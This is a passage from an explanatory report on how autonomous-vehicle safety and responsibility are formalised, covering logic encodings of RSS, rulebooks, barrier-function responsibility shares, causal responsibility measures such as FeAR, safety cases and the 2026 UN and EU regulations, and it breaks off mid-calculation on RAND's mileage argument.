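RSS expresses its rules through speeds and distances. Engineers can also write traffic rules in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". A program can then check a recorded or planned drive against a rule, one moment at a time.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translate the third RSS rule, on right of way. Let g mean that the others have granted the car the right of way, and p that the car is driving through the place where the routes cross. The core of the rule is

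□(¬g → ¬p),

which means that at every moment, if the car hasn't been granted the right of way, it isn't driving through. A car that enters a junction after two seconds and receives the right of way after three has broken the rule. The formula leaves g undefined, so someone still has to say in metres and seconds what counts as granting the right of way. The RSS definitions can help here. They allow a car to join from a side road, for instance, if the car with priority is far enough away to stop.

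The first version of the rule said that a car ought not to proceed unless everybody else had given way. This had an unwelcome consequence for a car that is sliding on a wet road and can't help proceeding. The rule can then be satisfied only if everybody else gives way, so in the logic it follows that the sliding car has an obligation to make them do so. The version above avoids this, but it needs a companion rule that somebody must receive the right of way, because otherwise every car could comply by waiting forever.

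"Always" also differs from "ought". In temporal logic, anything that is always true is true now, so writing an obligation with □, the symbol for "always", assumes that nobody ever breaks it. If somebody did, the logic would contain a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows, and it could no longer determine what the offender should do next. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore put the temporal formula inside a deontic logic, a logic of obligation, with an operator meaning "the car ought to see to it that". In their system, a car has an obligation if all of its best available actions would fulfil it. To determine which actions are best, someone has to assign values to the possible futures.

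### Rulebooks

The rules of RSS are designed not to conflict with one another, but ordinary traffic rules sometimes do. Suppose a van has broken down in an autonomous car's lane, next to a solid white line that drivers must not cross. If the car must always obey every rule, it can only wait behind the van.

A rulebook resolves such conflicts by ranking the rules. Each rule has a score for how badly a plan breaks it, with zero for full compliance. The car compares plans on the highest-ranked rule first and considers a lower rule only when the plans score equally on all the rules above it.

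| Plan | 1. Don't collide | 2. Keep a safe distance | 3. Don't cross the line | 4. Avoid delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a recovery lorry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,800 s |
| Pass now, close to an oncoming car | 0 | 12 m short | 5 s over the line | 0 |
| Pass once the oncoming car has gone | 0 | 0 | 5 s over the line | 10 s |

With the rules in this order, the car waits for half an hour, because no amount of time saved can make up for five seconds over the line. If the designer swaps the third and fourth rules, the car lets the oncoming car go by and then passes the van. But it would also cross a solid line to save a single second, as long as it kept a safe distance. Designers can make these outcomes less extreme by giving two rules the same rank and weighing their scores against each other, or by writing an exception for blocked lanes. They can also leave two rules unranked, in which case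 the rulebook doesn't rank some plans against each other.

Reviewers can read a strict ranking of rules, which makes a car's actions easier to explain. If a car crosses a line on the road, an engineer can point to the higher-ranked rule that justified it. This is harder when a planner adds up dozens of weighted penalties. Ranking the rules means deciding what matters most, and different societies may decide differently.

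### Avoidable harm without blame

Critics can object that a car may follow RSS perfectly and still do harm it could have avoided. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a pedestrian who waits at a red light by a zebra crossing while a car approaches on green. RSS allows the car to drive at normal speed on the assumption that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop safely, and the car hits them, the car isn't responsible under RSS.

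Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the pedestrian freezes in its path, there is no room to swerve, and the car can brake at 8 m/s² in an emergency. If the pedestrian is more than 65.4 m away, the car can stop at its ordinary braking rate and must do so. Between 35 m and 65.4 m, only hard braking will avoid the collision, and the fifth rule appears to require it. Within 35 m, the car can't stop in time. RSS defines an evasive manoeuvre as one that prevents the collision, so none exists at this distance and the car has no duty to make one. But braking hard from 30 m away would reduce the impact speed from 72 km/h to 32 km/h, which could save the pedestrian's life. By the definitions as written, a car with priority would be blameless whether or not it braked.

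The rules on braking permit another kind of harm. A front car may brake at any time, for no reason, at up to the assumed maximum rate, and a car that follows too closely and hits it is entirely at fault. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe a chain of three cars in which the first brakes repeatedly, forcing the second to brake, and the third runs into the second. RSS considers cars in pairs, so the first car has no duty concerning a crash between the other two. In their logic, failing to refrain from bringing about an accident, when one could have, is equivalent to bringing it about. They conclude that RSS allows cars to facilitate accidents between others.

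This crash can happen only if another driver breaks a rule, as defenders of RSS can point out. If the third driver had kept a safe distance, the repeated braking would have done no harm. Still, most people would say that a driver who sees the traffic behind is bunched up and keeps braking for no reason has done something wrong. RSS classifies each car separately as compliant or not, so it cannot assign the first driver a small part of the fault, as methods that divide responsibility into shares can.

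A better reply is that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues meant RSS as the minimum that every self-driving car must satisfy. They expect a separate driving policy to keep the car well away from the limits most of the time, and a manufacturer can also add a rule that the car must brake whenever this would make a collision milder. This answers the objection about the pedestrian if RSS is advice to engineers. It is less convincing if RSS is also used to decide who pays for accidents, which is one of the uses Hasuo describes. A company that is free of liability once it meets the minimum has less reason to go beyond it, and a company that makes driving systems proposed this minimum.

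### Errors of perception

The proofs concern the car's decisions, assuming it has correct information about where everything is. If its cameras miss a cyclist, the car can follow every rule with respect to what it has detected and still run the cyclist over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count such crashes as the car's fault, along with those caused by hardware failures and software bugs, and set a target of at most one per billion hours of driving (10⁻⁹ per hour). At that rate, an average American driver, who spends less than 300 hours a year on the road, would expect one such crash in 3.3 million years.

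Two kinds of perception error matter for safety. In a miss, the car takes a dangerous situation for a harmless one. In a ghost, it does the reverse, and may brake hard for nothing with another car close behind. To test directly whether such errors are rare enough, engineers would need more than a billion hours of driving data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose to get by with about 100,000 hours, by building three perception systems on different technologies and going by the majority. If each system makes each kind of error with probability at most p per hour, the combined system errs with probability at most

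6 · c · p²,

where c measures how much more often two systems fail together than they would by pure coincidence. With p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, the bound is 6 · 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target.

The argument depends on the value of c. If two systems always failed in the same conditions, c would be 100,000 and the second system would add nothing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons to expect c to be low. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects interfere with radar but not cameras. Heavy rain affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but it tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar detect objects that aren't there.

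These reasons are plausible, but 100,000 hours of data can't confirm them. If c were 1,000, the combined system could make 600 times as many dangerous errors as the target allows, and a 100,000-hour test would still have a 94% chance of recording none. The data can show that each system is good enough alone, but the billionfold figure also depends on the systems failing independently, and engineers have to justify that claim from their understanding of how the sensors work.

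## Responsibility as a measured share of avoidance or of cause

When two cars reach a merge at the same moment, one driver often slows down a little while the other speeds up a little. Both help to avoid a collision, though perhaps not equally. RSS only classifies cars as compliant or non-compliant, so it cannot represent unequal contributions. Some researchers therefore treat responsibility as a quantity that can be larger for one agent (a driver, car or robot) than for another.

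"Responsibility" refers to two different quantities. Control engineers use it for each agent's share of the work of avoiding a collision. Researchers who study causation use it for how far each agent's action brought about an outcome or restricted what others could do. A driver who brakes as hard as possible before a crash may do most of the work to avoid it and still have caused it by following too closely.

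### Dividing a barrier constraint

Suppose two robots drive towards each other along a corridor too narrow for them to pass, and each can set its speed at will. Let h be the gap between them in metres and let α(h) = h. The gap shrinks at the sum of their speeds, v₁ and v₂, so the barrier condition is v₁ + v₂ ≤ h. When they are 2 m apart, their speeds may total at most 2 m/s, but the condition doesn't determine how to divide that total between them. If each robot can reach 2 m/s and must allow for the other doing so, neither may move forwards.

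Cosner and colleagues avoid this standstill with a responsibility-aware CBF, which gives each agent a part of the constraint. With N agents, the rate of change of h is a sum

D + B₁u₁ + … + B_N u_N,

where D is the part that no agent's present control affects and B_i u_i is the part due to agent i. The ordinary barrier condition requires this sum plus α(h) to be at least zero. In the divided version, agent i answers for its own term and an equal part of everything else:

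B_i u_i + (D + α(h))/N ≥ γ_i.

If γ_i is zero for everyone, the agents share the work evenly. A positive γ_i gives agent i more of the work and a negative one gives it less. The values can change with the situation, but they must always add up to at least zero.

Adding the N inequalities together proves safety. The left-hand sides add up to the whole barrier expression and the right-hand sides to the sum of the γ_i, which is at least zero, so the ordinary barrier condition holds. In the corridor, when the robots are 2 m apart, each robot's inequality becomes v_i ≤ 1 − γ_i. With γ₁ = 0.25 and γ₂ = −0.25, the first robot may drive at up to 0.75 m/s and the second at up to 1.25 m/s, for a combined 2 m/s.

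The proof requires all N inequalities to hold. Suppose the robots have equal shares, but the second ignores its limit and drives at 1.5 m/s throughout. The first keeps to its share, slowing from 1 m/s towards zero as the gap closes, but the second still runs into it after about a second. To prevent the collision, the first would have had to reverse at 1.5 m/s, which is more than its share requires. The theorem therefore applies only when every robot complies, whereas a worst-case constraint is stricter for each robot but doesn't rely on the others. Every agent must also be able to deliver its share, so the theorem doesn't cover an allocation that relies on a lorry braking harder than it can.

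An earlier model by Lyu, Luo and Dolan multiplied each agent's part by a factor instead of adding a term. This works if there is a budget to divide, like the 2 m/s in the corridor. Two cars that are already approaching each other fast may instead have a shortfall that they must make up by braking. Cosner and colleagues chose an additive term because it covers both cases.

### Weighting each agent's deviation

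Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, define responsibility as an agent's willingness to deviate from what it wants to do so that others stay safe. They prefer this to estimating how much a driver cares about other people in general, because a driver's goals mix safety with many other things. Their model is a safety filter that covers all the agents at once:

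choose u₁, …, u_N to minimise γ₁|u₁ − u₁*|² + … + γ_N|u_N − u_N*|², subject to the shared barrier condition,

where u_i* is the control that agent i would choose if it were alone. The full version also includes a small penalty on large controls and a slack term for situations in which no controls satisfy the condition. The slack term removes the safety guarantee, but Remy and colleagues use the filter to describe how people behave, so they don't need one.

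In the corridor, suppose both robots want to drive at 1.5 m/s. Their speeds would add up to 3 m/s and only 2 m/s is allowed, so the robots have to slow down by 1 m/s in total. Give the first robot a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 3. If they slow down by d₁ and d₂, the filter minimises

d₁² + 3d₂², subject to d₁ + d₂ = 1.

At the minimum, slowing either robot slightly more must increase the objective by the same amount, so d₁ = 3d₂. The first robot slows by 0.75 m/s to 0.75 m/s, and the second slows by 0.25 m/s to 1.25 m/s.

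These are the same speeds as in the earlier calculation, but γ now has the opposite meaning. A larger γ means more responsibility in the 2023 work by Cosner and colleagues, but less in the 2024 filter and its 2026 successor, where it increases the penalty for deviating. If we scale the weights of 1 and 3 to add up to 1, as in the 2024 version, the first robot's γ is 0.25 under both conventions. The second robot's γ is −0.25 under the 2023 convention and 0.75 under the 2024 one.

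The two methods also behave differently when one robot's desired speed is low. If the second robot's desired speed is only 0.5 m/s, the two desired speeds add up to 2 m/s and the weighted filter changes neither. The divided constraint would still hold the first robot to 0.75 m/s, even though the second isn't using its full allowance. However, a robot can apply the divided constraint without knowing the other's desired speed, which the weighted filter requires.

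### Learning shares from traffic

No dataset of recorded traffic includes labels for responsibility, so Remy and colleagues infer the weights from the recorded controls. They guess the weights, run the filter, compare the resulting controls with the recorded ones, and adjust the weights to reduce the difference. The filter is a quadratic program, so a computer can calculate how a small change in each weight would change the controls. A neural network can then learn to choose weights that suit the situation. In the corridor, recorded speeds of 0.75 and 1.25 m/s imply weights in the ratio 1 to 3 if both robots had a desired speed of 1.5 m/s.

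If the first robot's desired speed had been only 1 m/s, the same recording would mean that each robot had slowed by 0.25 m/s, and their shares would be equal. An observer cannot tell from the recording which case is true. Cosner and colleagues describe the same difficulty as the question of whether a driver acted because they wanted to or because they had to. A driver who slows down near a junction may be yielding or looking for a parking space.

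Cosner and colleagues respond by choosing the largest γ consistent with the recorded behaviour. Suppose a robot was recorded driving at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.75 m/s in three meetings with another robot, each at a gap of 2 m. Any γ up to 0.25 is consistent with all three speeds. A larger γ permits fewer speeds, which makes each permitted speed more probable, so the recordings are most likely if γ is 0.25. This argument doesn't require knowing the robot's goal.

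The method depends on someone in the recordings having pushed against the limit. If every robot moved more cautiously than it had to, that preference is counted as a duty and the estimate of γ is too high. This error makes a controller more cautious, but in a crash investigation it could make a driver appear to have broken a duty that nobody had. Reckless drivers make the estimate too low, because their behaviour lowers the largest γ that fits the data.

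In 2024, Remy and colleagues made an assumption about what each driver wanted and expressed it in a formula they wrote by hand. They acknowledge that finding the best formula is difficult.

Both methods have produced plausible shares. Cosner and colleagues trained a network on recordings from Boston's Seaport district, and it gave the car behind more responsibility than the car in front. It also gave a car stopped at a junction more responsibility when another car was crossing. The recordings didn't include lane directions, so the researchers excluded pairs of cars whose headings differed by more than 100 degrees, which removed head-on encounters from the training data.

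Remy and colleagues used recordings of pairs of people in a driving simulator who had to swap lanes within a short distance. When they trained their network on drives in which a faster car overtook from behind, it learned that the slower car yields. When they trained it on drives in which both cars started level at the same speed, it split responsibility equally in every situation. Which driver yielded varied between these drives, and because the model gives only one answer for each situation, it could only produce a compromise.

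### A probabilistic model on the INTERACTION dataset

Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, produce a range of possible allocations for each scene instead of a single one. Their network combines the cars' recent movements with random numbers to produce a set of weights, and the weighted filter turns these into accelerations. Different random numbers give different allocations for the same scene. In a test on artificial encounters, where the weights were about 0.8 and 0.2 half of the time and the reverse otherwise, the model recovered both patterns.

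Remy and colleagues then took 30,000 data points from five minutes of driving in the INTERACTION dataset, filmed by drone at a multi-way junction. The model covers up to six cars at a time and assumes that every driver wants to reach 10 m/s, the highest speed in the scene. Since nobody knows the true shares of responsibility, they could only check how well their estimates predicted the cars' positions over the next second. They counted a prediction as a miss if it was more than 1 m off at any point in that second.

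| Method | Average error | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every driver does what the model assumes they want | 0.406 m | 49.3% |
| Weights without restriction | 0.221 m | 9.31% |
| Weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 | 0.178 m | 10.1% |
| Weights of zero or more | 0.185 m | 9.80% |
| Weights down to a small negative limit | 0.216 m | 8.74% |
| Weights between −1 and 1 | 0.209 m | 8.83% |
| Network that predicts accelerations directly, without shares | 0.140 m | 1.27% |

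All five versions with shares do much better than the assumed desires alone. The network without shares does better still, with about a seventh as many misses as the best version with shares. Someone who only wants to predict traffic would leave the shares out. Remy and colleagues say forecasting isn't their aim, and they value the shares because people can interpret them.

The two versions with the lowest average errors of the five are the least informative about responsibility, because they gave every car the same weight in every scene. Most cars in the recording travelled at nearly constant speed, so a model could predict them well without learning which cars yield to which. A low prediction error is therefore weak evidence that the shares are right.

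Remy and colleagues also examine one episode with three cars, using the version of the model with weights between −1 and 1. A red car waits for a blue one to cross while a green car arrives. At first the model finds two likely allocations of responsibility between the red and green cars. Later it gives more to the green car, which reached the junction after the red one. This matches their intuition, but they selected this single episode. The model takes 0.46 seconds for 32 possible allocations, which is slow for use in a moving car.

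### Robots that agree on who gives way

An operator who owns all the robots in a warehouse or a drone swarm can assign their duties instead of learning customs from data. Assigning duties matters most in a crowd, where each robot may have a dozen constraints to satisfy and several robots may swerve to resolve the same conflict. In the corridor, if each robot assumes that the other will continue at 1.5 m/s, both slow down by 1 m/s, which is twice the necessary correction.

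In *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters*, Autenrieb and Spiller (2025) let neighbouring robots bid for the duty to avoid a collision. Each robot calculates the smallest change to its acceleration that would keep the pair apart if it acted alone, and bids the square of that change. The lower bidder enforces the constraint that keeps them apart, and the other robot may ignore it unless the two are so close that both must act. Each robot can hold only a limited number of these duties. If neither robot can manage alone, both enforce the constraint until one can. They simulated groups of 3, 8 and 20 robots in a 6 m by 6 m square and report that the robots kept a safe distance, but they didn't test the same groups without the auction.

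*Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that assigns all responsibilities centrally. It minimises an overall objective function while requiring at least one robot in every pair to be responsible. In a simulation with 100 robots and no acceleration limits, all the robots reached their destinations in 7.50 seconds, compared with 22.60 seconds when each robot enforced all its constraints itself.

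The central optimisation can be solved one pair of robots at a time, because the penalty for each duty doesn't depend on a robot's other duties and the only constraint applies to each pair separately. The best solution gives each duty to the robot in the pair with the lower penalty, which the two could work out by exchanging two numbers. If the measure is squared corrections, though, splitting a duty can be better than giving it all to one robot. In the corridor, the squared corrections total 0.5 for an even split, 1 when one robot takes the whole duty and 2 when the response is duplicated. The large time saving in the simulation probably comes from removing duplicated responses.

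Their safety theorem assumes that every robot can carry out its assigned duties and never underestimates how hard a neighbour is accelerating towards it. The second assumption can easily fail. Autenrieb and colleagues suggest that communicating robots may expect each other to accelerate away equally hard. But if the allocation has relieved the neighbour of its duty, the neighbour may do nothing, and the responsible robot will have made only half of the necessary correction.

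### The degree of responsibility for an outcome

George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) object in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* that the notions of responsibility in planning software for self-driving cars are not grounded in ethics or philosophy. They start from causal responsibility, which they regard as a prerequisite for moral responsibility and blame.

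The best-known formula for it comes from Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*. A simple test for a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it. This test fails when there are more causes than necessary. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single voter could have changed the result, so by the simple test nobody caused it. Chockler and Halpern count the smallest number k of other changes that would make a given vote decisive, and define the degree of responsibility as

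1/(k + 1).

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch changed the winner, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and has a degree of 1. An action that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

Degrees of responsibility measure how close an action came to being decisive, and Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They don't divide a fixed total, since the degrees of the six winning voters add up to 6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that they don't behave like probabilities either, although they lie between 0 and 1.

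In traffic, this measure can oddly lower one party's responsibility because another was also negligent. Suppose a driver follows at 20 m/s with a gap of 20 m, and the car in front slows at 4 m/s². An attentive driver with sound brakes would need a gap of only 10 m to avoid a crash. This driver is looking at a phone and reacts a second late, which raises the necessary gap to 30 m. A garage has also neglected the brakes, which can slow the car at only 2.5 m/s² and would require a gap of 40 m even with an attentive driver. Either fault alone would have caused the crash, so the driver and the garage each have a degree of 1/2. With sound brakes, the same driver behaviour would have had a degree of 1, so the garage's negligence has halved the driver's responsibility. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law often doesn't reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility just because there was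 another.

They also propose weights for causes of different sizes. In their example, a porch collapses under 900 pounds of rubbish from one person and 100 from another. They say the porch can bear 999 pounds, but then removing either load would have prevented the collapse, so both people have a degree of 1 with or without weights. The example needs a lower limit, such as 99 pounds. Either load would then have been enough to collapse the porch, and the weighted degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1.

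Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility, defining blame as the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected before acting. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has a live bullet and no one knows which, the marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. In RSS, by contrast, blame follows from breaking a rule.

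This definition helps with the earlier chain of three cars, in which the first driver brakes needlessly and the third car runs into the second. If the crash would not have happened without that braking, the first driver and the third driver, who was following too closely, both have a degree of responsibility of 1. The first driver's degree of blame is the probability they assigned, before braking, to the third car being too close. It might be 0.05 for a driver who had no reason to think so, and 0.6 for one who could see in the mirror that the traffic was bunched up. A court could instead use the probability that a careful driver would have assigned, and Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories differ over which state of knowledge counts.

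### Reducing what others can do

Voters can abstain, but a driver in moving traffic cannot opt out, since keeping still or keeping going affects other people too. George and colleagues therefore compare each action with a prescribed default, which they call the *move de rigueur*. The defaults must be consistent, so that nobody collides if everyone follows them. The measure, feasible action-space reduction (FeAR), is the proportion of another agent's collision-free actions that an action removes:

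FeAR of i on j = (n_default − n_actual) / n_default,

where n_default is the number of collision-free actions that j would have if i made the default move, and n_actual is the number that j has in fact. The result is limited to values between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means that i has left j no safe action. A negative value means that i has given j more room than the default would have, which George and colleagues call courteous.

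An example of FeAR has two agents on a short lane divided into cells, where the default is to stay put. If the left-hand agent stays, the right-hand agent has six safe moves. If the left-hand agent moves one cell to the right, the right-hand agent has five, so the left-hand agent's FeAR is 1/6. When the right-hand agent also moves one cell to the right, it raises the left-hand agent's safe moves from four to five, for a FeAR of −1/4. If the default were for both to move one cell to the right, as on a road where cars aren't supposed to stop, both values would be zero by definition.

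The original measure covers a single instant on a grid. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) extends it to continuous movement and also uses it to guide an agent's decisions. When two cars both block a driver's only way out, moving just one of them would not free the driver, so each car may have a FeAR of zero even though the driver has no safe action. To address this, *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends the measure to groups of agents.

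### One rear-end crash

The causal measures can differ widely in the two-car scene. Suppose the gap is 20 m and the front car makes an emergency stop, so the cars collide.

The cars would not have touched if the front car had braked at 4 m/s² or if the rear car had kept a gap of 35 m. Either change would have been enough by itself, so the emergency stop and the short gap each have a degree of responsibility of 1.

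To calculate FeAR, suppose the rear driver can brake at 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 m/s² and the front driver's default is to hold a steady speed. All five choices are safe under that default, but none is safe after the emergency stop, because the rear car would have to brake at 5.7 m/s². The front driver's FeAR on the rear driver is therefore 1. If the rear driver's default is to brake fully, the rear driver's FeAR on the front driver is 0.

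This is almost the reverse of RSS, under which the rear driver is to blame for following too closely. The short gap doesn't count here because it already existed when the front driver braked. An investigator could instead apply the measure to the moment when the rear driver closed up from 41 m to 20 m. If the front driver could hold a steady speed or brake at 2, 4 or 8 m/s², closing up removed the 8 m/s² option, one of the four, so the FeAR is 0.25. The result depends on which moment the investigator chooses, which the formula doesn't specify.

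### Control, prediction, crash analysis and moral judgement

| Measure | What someone must supply | Most suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Divided barrier constraint (Cosner and colleagues) | A barrier function and a γ for each agent | Control, if the others comply |
| Weighted deviation (Remy and colleagues) | What each agent wanted to do | Describing who yields, with some loss of predictive accuracy |
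| Degree of responsibility (Chockler and Halpern) | A causal model of what happened | Finding the decisive actions in a crash |
| FeAR (George and colleagues) | Default moves and a list of possible actions | Finding who left whom without a safe action |

A car's controller needs a limit that it can check many times a second, and the divided constraint provides one. The degree of responsibility is unsuitable for this because Chockler and Halpern prove that computing it is extremely hard for large causal models. The learned shares describe what drivers usually do, which isn't always what they should do. If most drivers in a city yield to pushy ones, a network trained on their behaviour will give the pushy drivers a smaller share of the responsibility for avoiding collisions.

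The causal measures have an advantage for crash analysis because they don't require investigators to know how road users normally share the work of avoiding collisions. Cosner and colleagues have also applied their learned shares to two crashes, though they call their interpretation of the results subjective.

None of these measures is sufficient for moral judgement. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the degree of responsibility qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility, so it may capture part of what they have in mind. But Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions, which they consider necessary for moral questions. A driver who brakes hard for a child and one who brakes hard to frighten a tailgater can both have a degree of responsibility of 1 for the resulting rear-end crash.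 FeAR distinguishes between these drivers only if someone has already set stopping for a child as the default move.

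## Safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, argued from evidence

A barrier function or a rule of blame applies to one kind of encounter at a time, but a regulator who approves a self-driving car has to judge the whole vehicle over years of traffic. Many safety engineers doubt that a single formula is enough for that judgement. A formula covers only the hazards somebody thought of, and nobody has a complete list of what can go wrong on a public road. How much risk is acceptable is also a social judgement, as Habli argues.

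The proof behind the 35 m gap in the car-following scene leaves out worn brakes, a third car that cuts in, and a camera that fails to detect the front car when the sun is low. Engineers can add each of these to the model only if they think of it.

People can disagree about whom a car should protect. In May 2026, UN experts drafting rules for automated driving considered a proposal from the group Sentient Futures to count animals as road users. Some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the experts put off the question until July, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

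Engineers who take this view ask the manufacturer for a safety case instead of a single proof.

### A safety case for the rear car

A safety case has three parts. The claims are what the manufacturer wants a reviewer to accept, the evidence consists of proofs, tests and data, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claims. Suppose the maker of the rear car claims that, on dry motorways at up to 20 m/s, the car poses no unreasonable risk of running into the vehicle in front. An invented case for this claim might look as follows.

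| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A 35 m gap is enough if the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | Proof from the equations of motion | A front car that hits a stationary lorry |
| The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more within half a second | Tests on 300 cars, all of which passed | Worn brakes and tyres |
| The car measures the gap accurately | Comparison with better sensors over 10,000 km | Vehicles or weather that the test drives missed |
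| The car regains its distance after another car cuts in | 5,000 simulated cut-ins | Simulated drivers who behave better than real ones |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Crash records of human drivers | A reviewer who rejects the comparison |

If the claims in the first three rows hold, the car will not hit a car in front that brakes within the assumed limit. The fourth claim covers cut-ins, where the proof does not apply, and the fifth covers the remaining risk.

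If 1% of the cars had weak brakes, 300 cars picked at random would all pass the brake test with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if all 300 pass, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such cars have weak brakes. But if the 300 cars were new, the result does not support the same claim about four-year-old cars, so the safety case also needs an inspection schedule or software that detects when braking gets worse.

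A proof can serve as evidence in a safety case, but it supports only one claim among several. A safety case can still miss unknown hazards, because the people who write it can overlook the same things as people who write a formula. Its advantage is that a reviewer can see what the manufacturer relied on, and the manufacturer can revise the case when a new hazard turns up.

### The UN rules of June 2026

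On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for international vehicle standards, adopted two parallel sets of rules built around safety cases. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they have different legal effects. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the members that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. This regulation serves as a template for national rules. Both cover systems that do all the driving within stated conditions, including systems that may ask a person to take over.

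Under the central principle of the January draft, an automated driving system must not expose people to unreasonable risk and must drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026) describes the adopted global regulation in nearly the same terms.

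Formulas are meant to replace words like "unreasonable", "competent" and "careful", but the drafters have mostly left that task to manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept for comparison. Each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the concept and how it allows for national differences. It could use a model of a reference driver, compare behaviour, or combine several methods, and the guidance would not presume that any method is better. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same requirement with different definitions of careful driving. The experts have put the question on the agenda again for a meeting in December 2026.

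Manufacturers must have a safety management system, an audited set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to retirement. They must test the car in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that each test environment is credible. The driving system must cope with normal traffic, critical situations and its own failures. Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them and report safety-related events, and each car must carry a recorder. The safety case brings this evidence together. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes it as the draft's "center of gravity". Authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests if they doubt the evidence.

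The rules rely less on numbers than most vehicle regulation does. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The annexes do contain numbers. One table in the draft global regulation, for example, has a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s², which happens to be how hard the rear car brakes in the car-following scene. Such a threshold can precisely define a category of events, but it doesn't determine how many of them a fleet may have.

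A proposal from the engineering association SAE shows how hard it is to define "unreasonable risk". As GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises it, a performance problem would count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed that it was one. The definition is circular, but it specifies what manufacturers should analyse and prevents reviewers from treating every flaw as disqualifying.

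In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements in No. 185 with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Without an agreed assessment, two authorities may check the same requirement differently, even though each must accept the other's approvals.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected start date about a month after the vote, but the 1958 agreement gives members six months to object. The United Nations (2026) notified them on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as legally adopted and enter into force when the six months end, so the earliest date is about 30 January 2027.

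The vote established the global technical regulation immediately, but each country still has to decide what to put into its own law. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, explained this before the vote in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Since July, NHTSA has been collecting comments on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on the safety case. Comments are open until 31 July 2027.

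### The EU's comparison with manual driving

The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since September 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles on fixed routes, and automated parking. Unlike the UN principle, the original text, since amended, explicitly defines unreasonable risk. Under this definition, a risk is unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

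This definition can be more lenient than a comparison with a competent and careful driver. Suppose manually driven cars injure 100 people over a certain distance, 30 of them because a driver was drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. An automated fleet that injures 90 people over the same distance has a lower risk, so it meets the definition. A competent and careful driver would have avoided most of those 30 injuries, so a benchmark based on such a driver would be closer to 70 injuries, and the fleet would fail.

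The European Commission requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime, so a good record on motorways would not make up for a bad one at crossings. In an annex, it suggests one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour) as an indicative criterion for putting a system on the market, and lets manufacturers use other measures if they can justify them. Mobileye's target is a hundred times stricter, at one crash caused by errors in its own system per billion hours.

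### How many miles are enough?

Crash records could show that an automated fleet kills fewer people than human drivers do, without anyone having to agree on a theory of careful driving. But *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, showed that fatal crashes are so rare that the fleet would have to drive a very long way to provide this evidence.

They took the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a fleet has a true death rate of λ per mile and drives n miles. If deaths happen independently and at a constant rate, the probability of none at all is

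P(no deaths) = e^(−λn).

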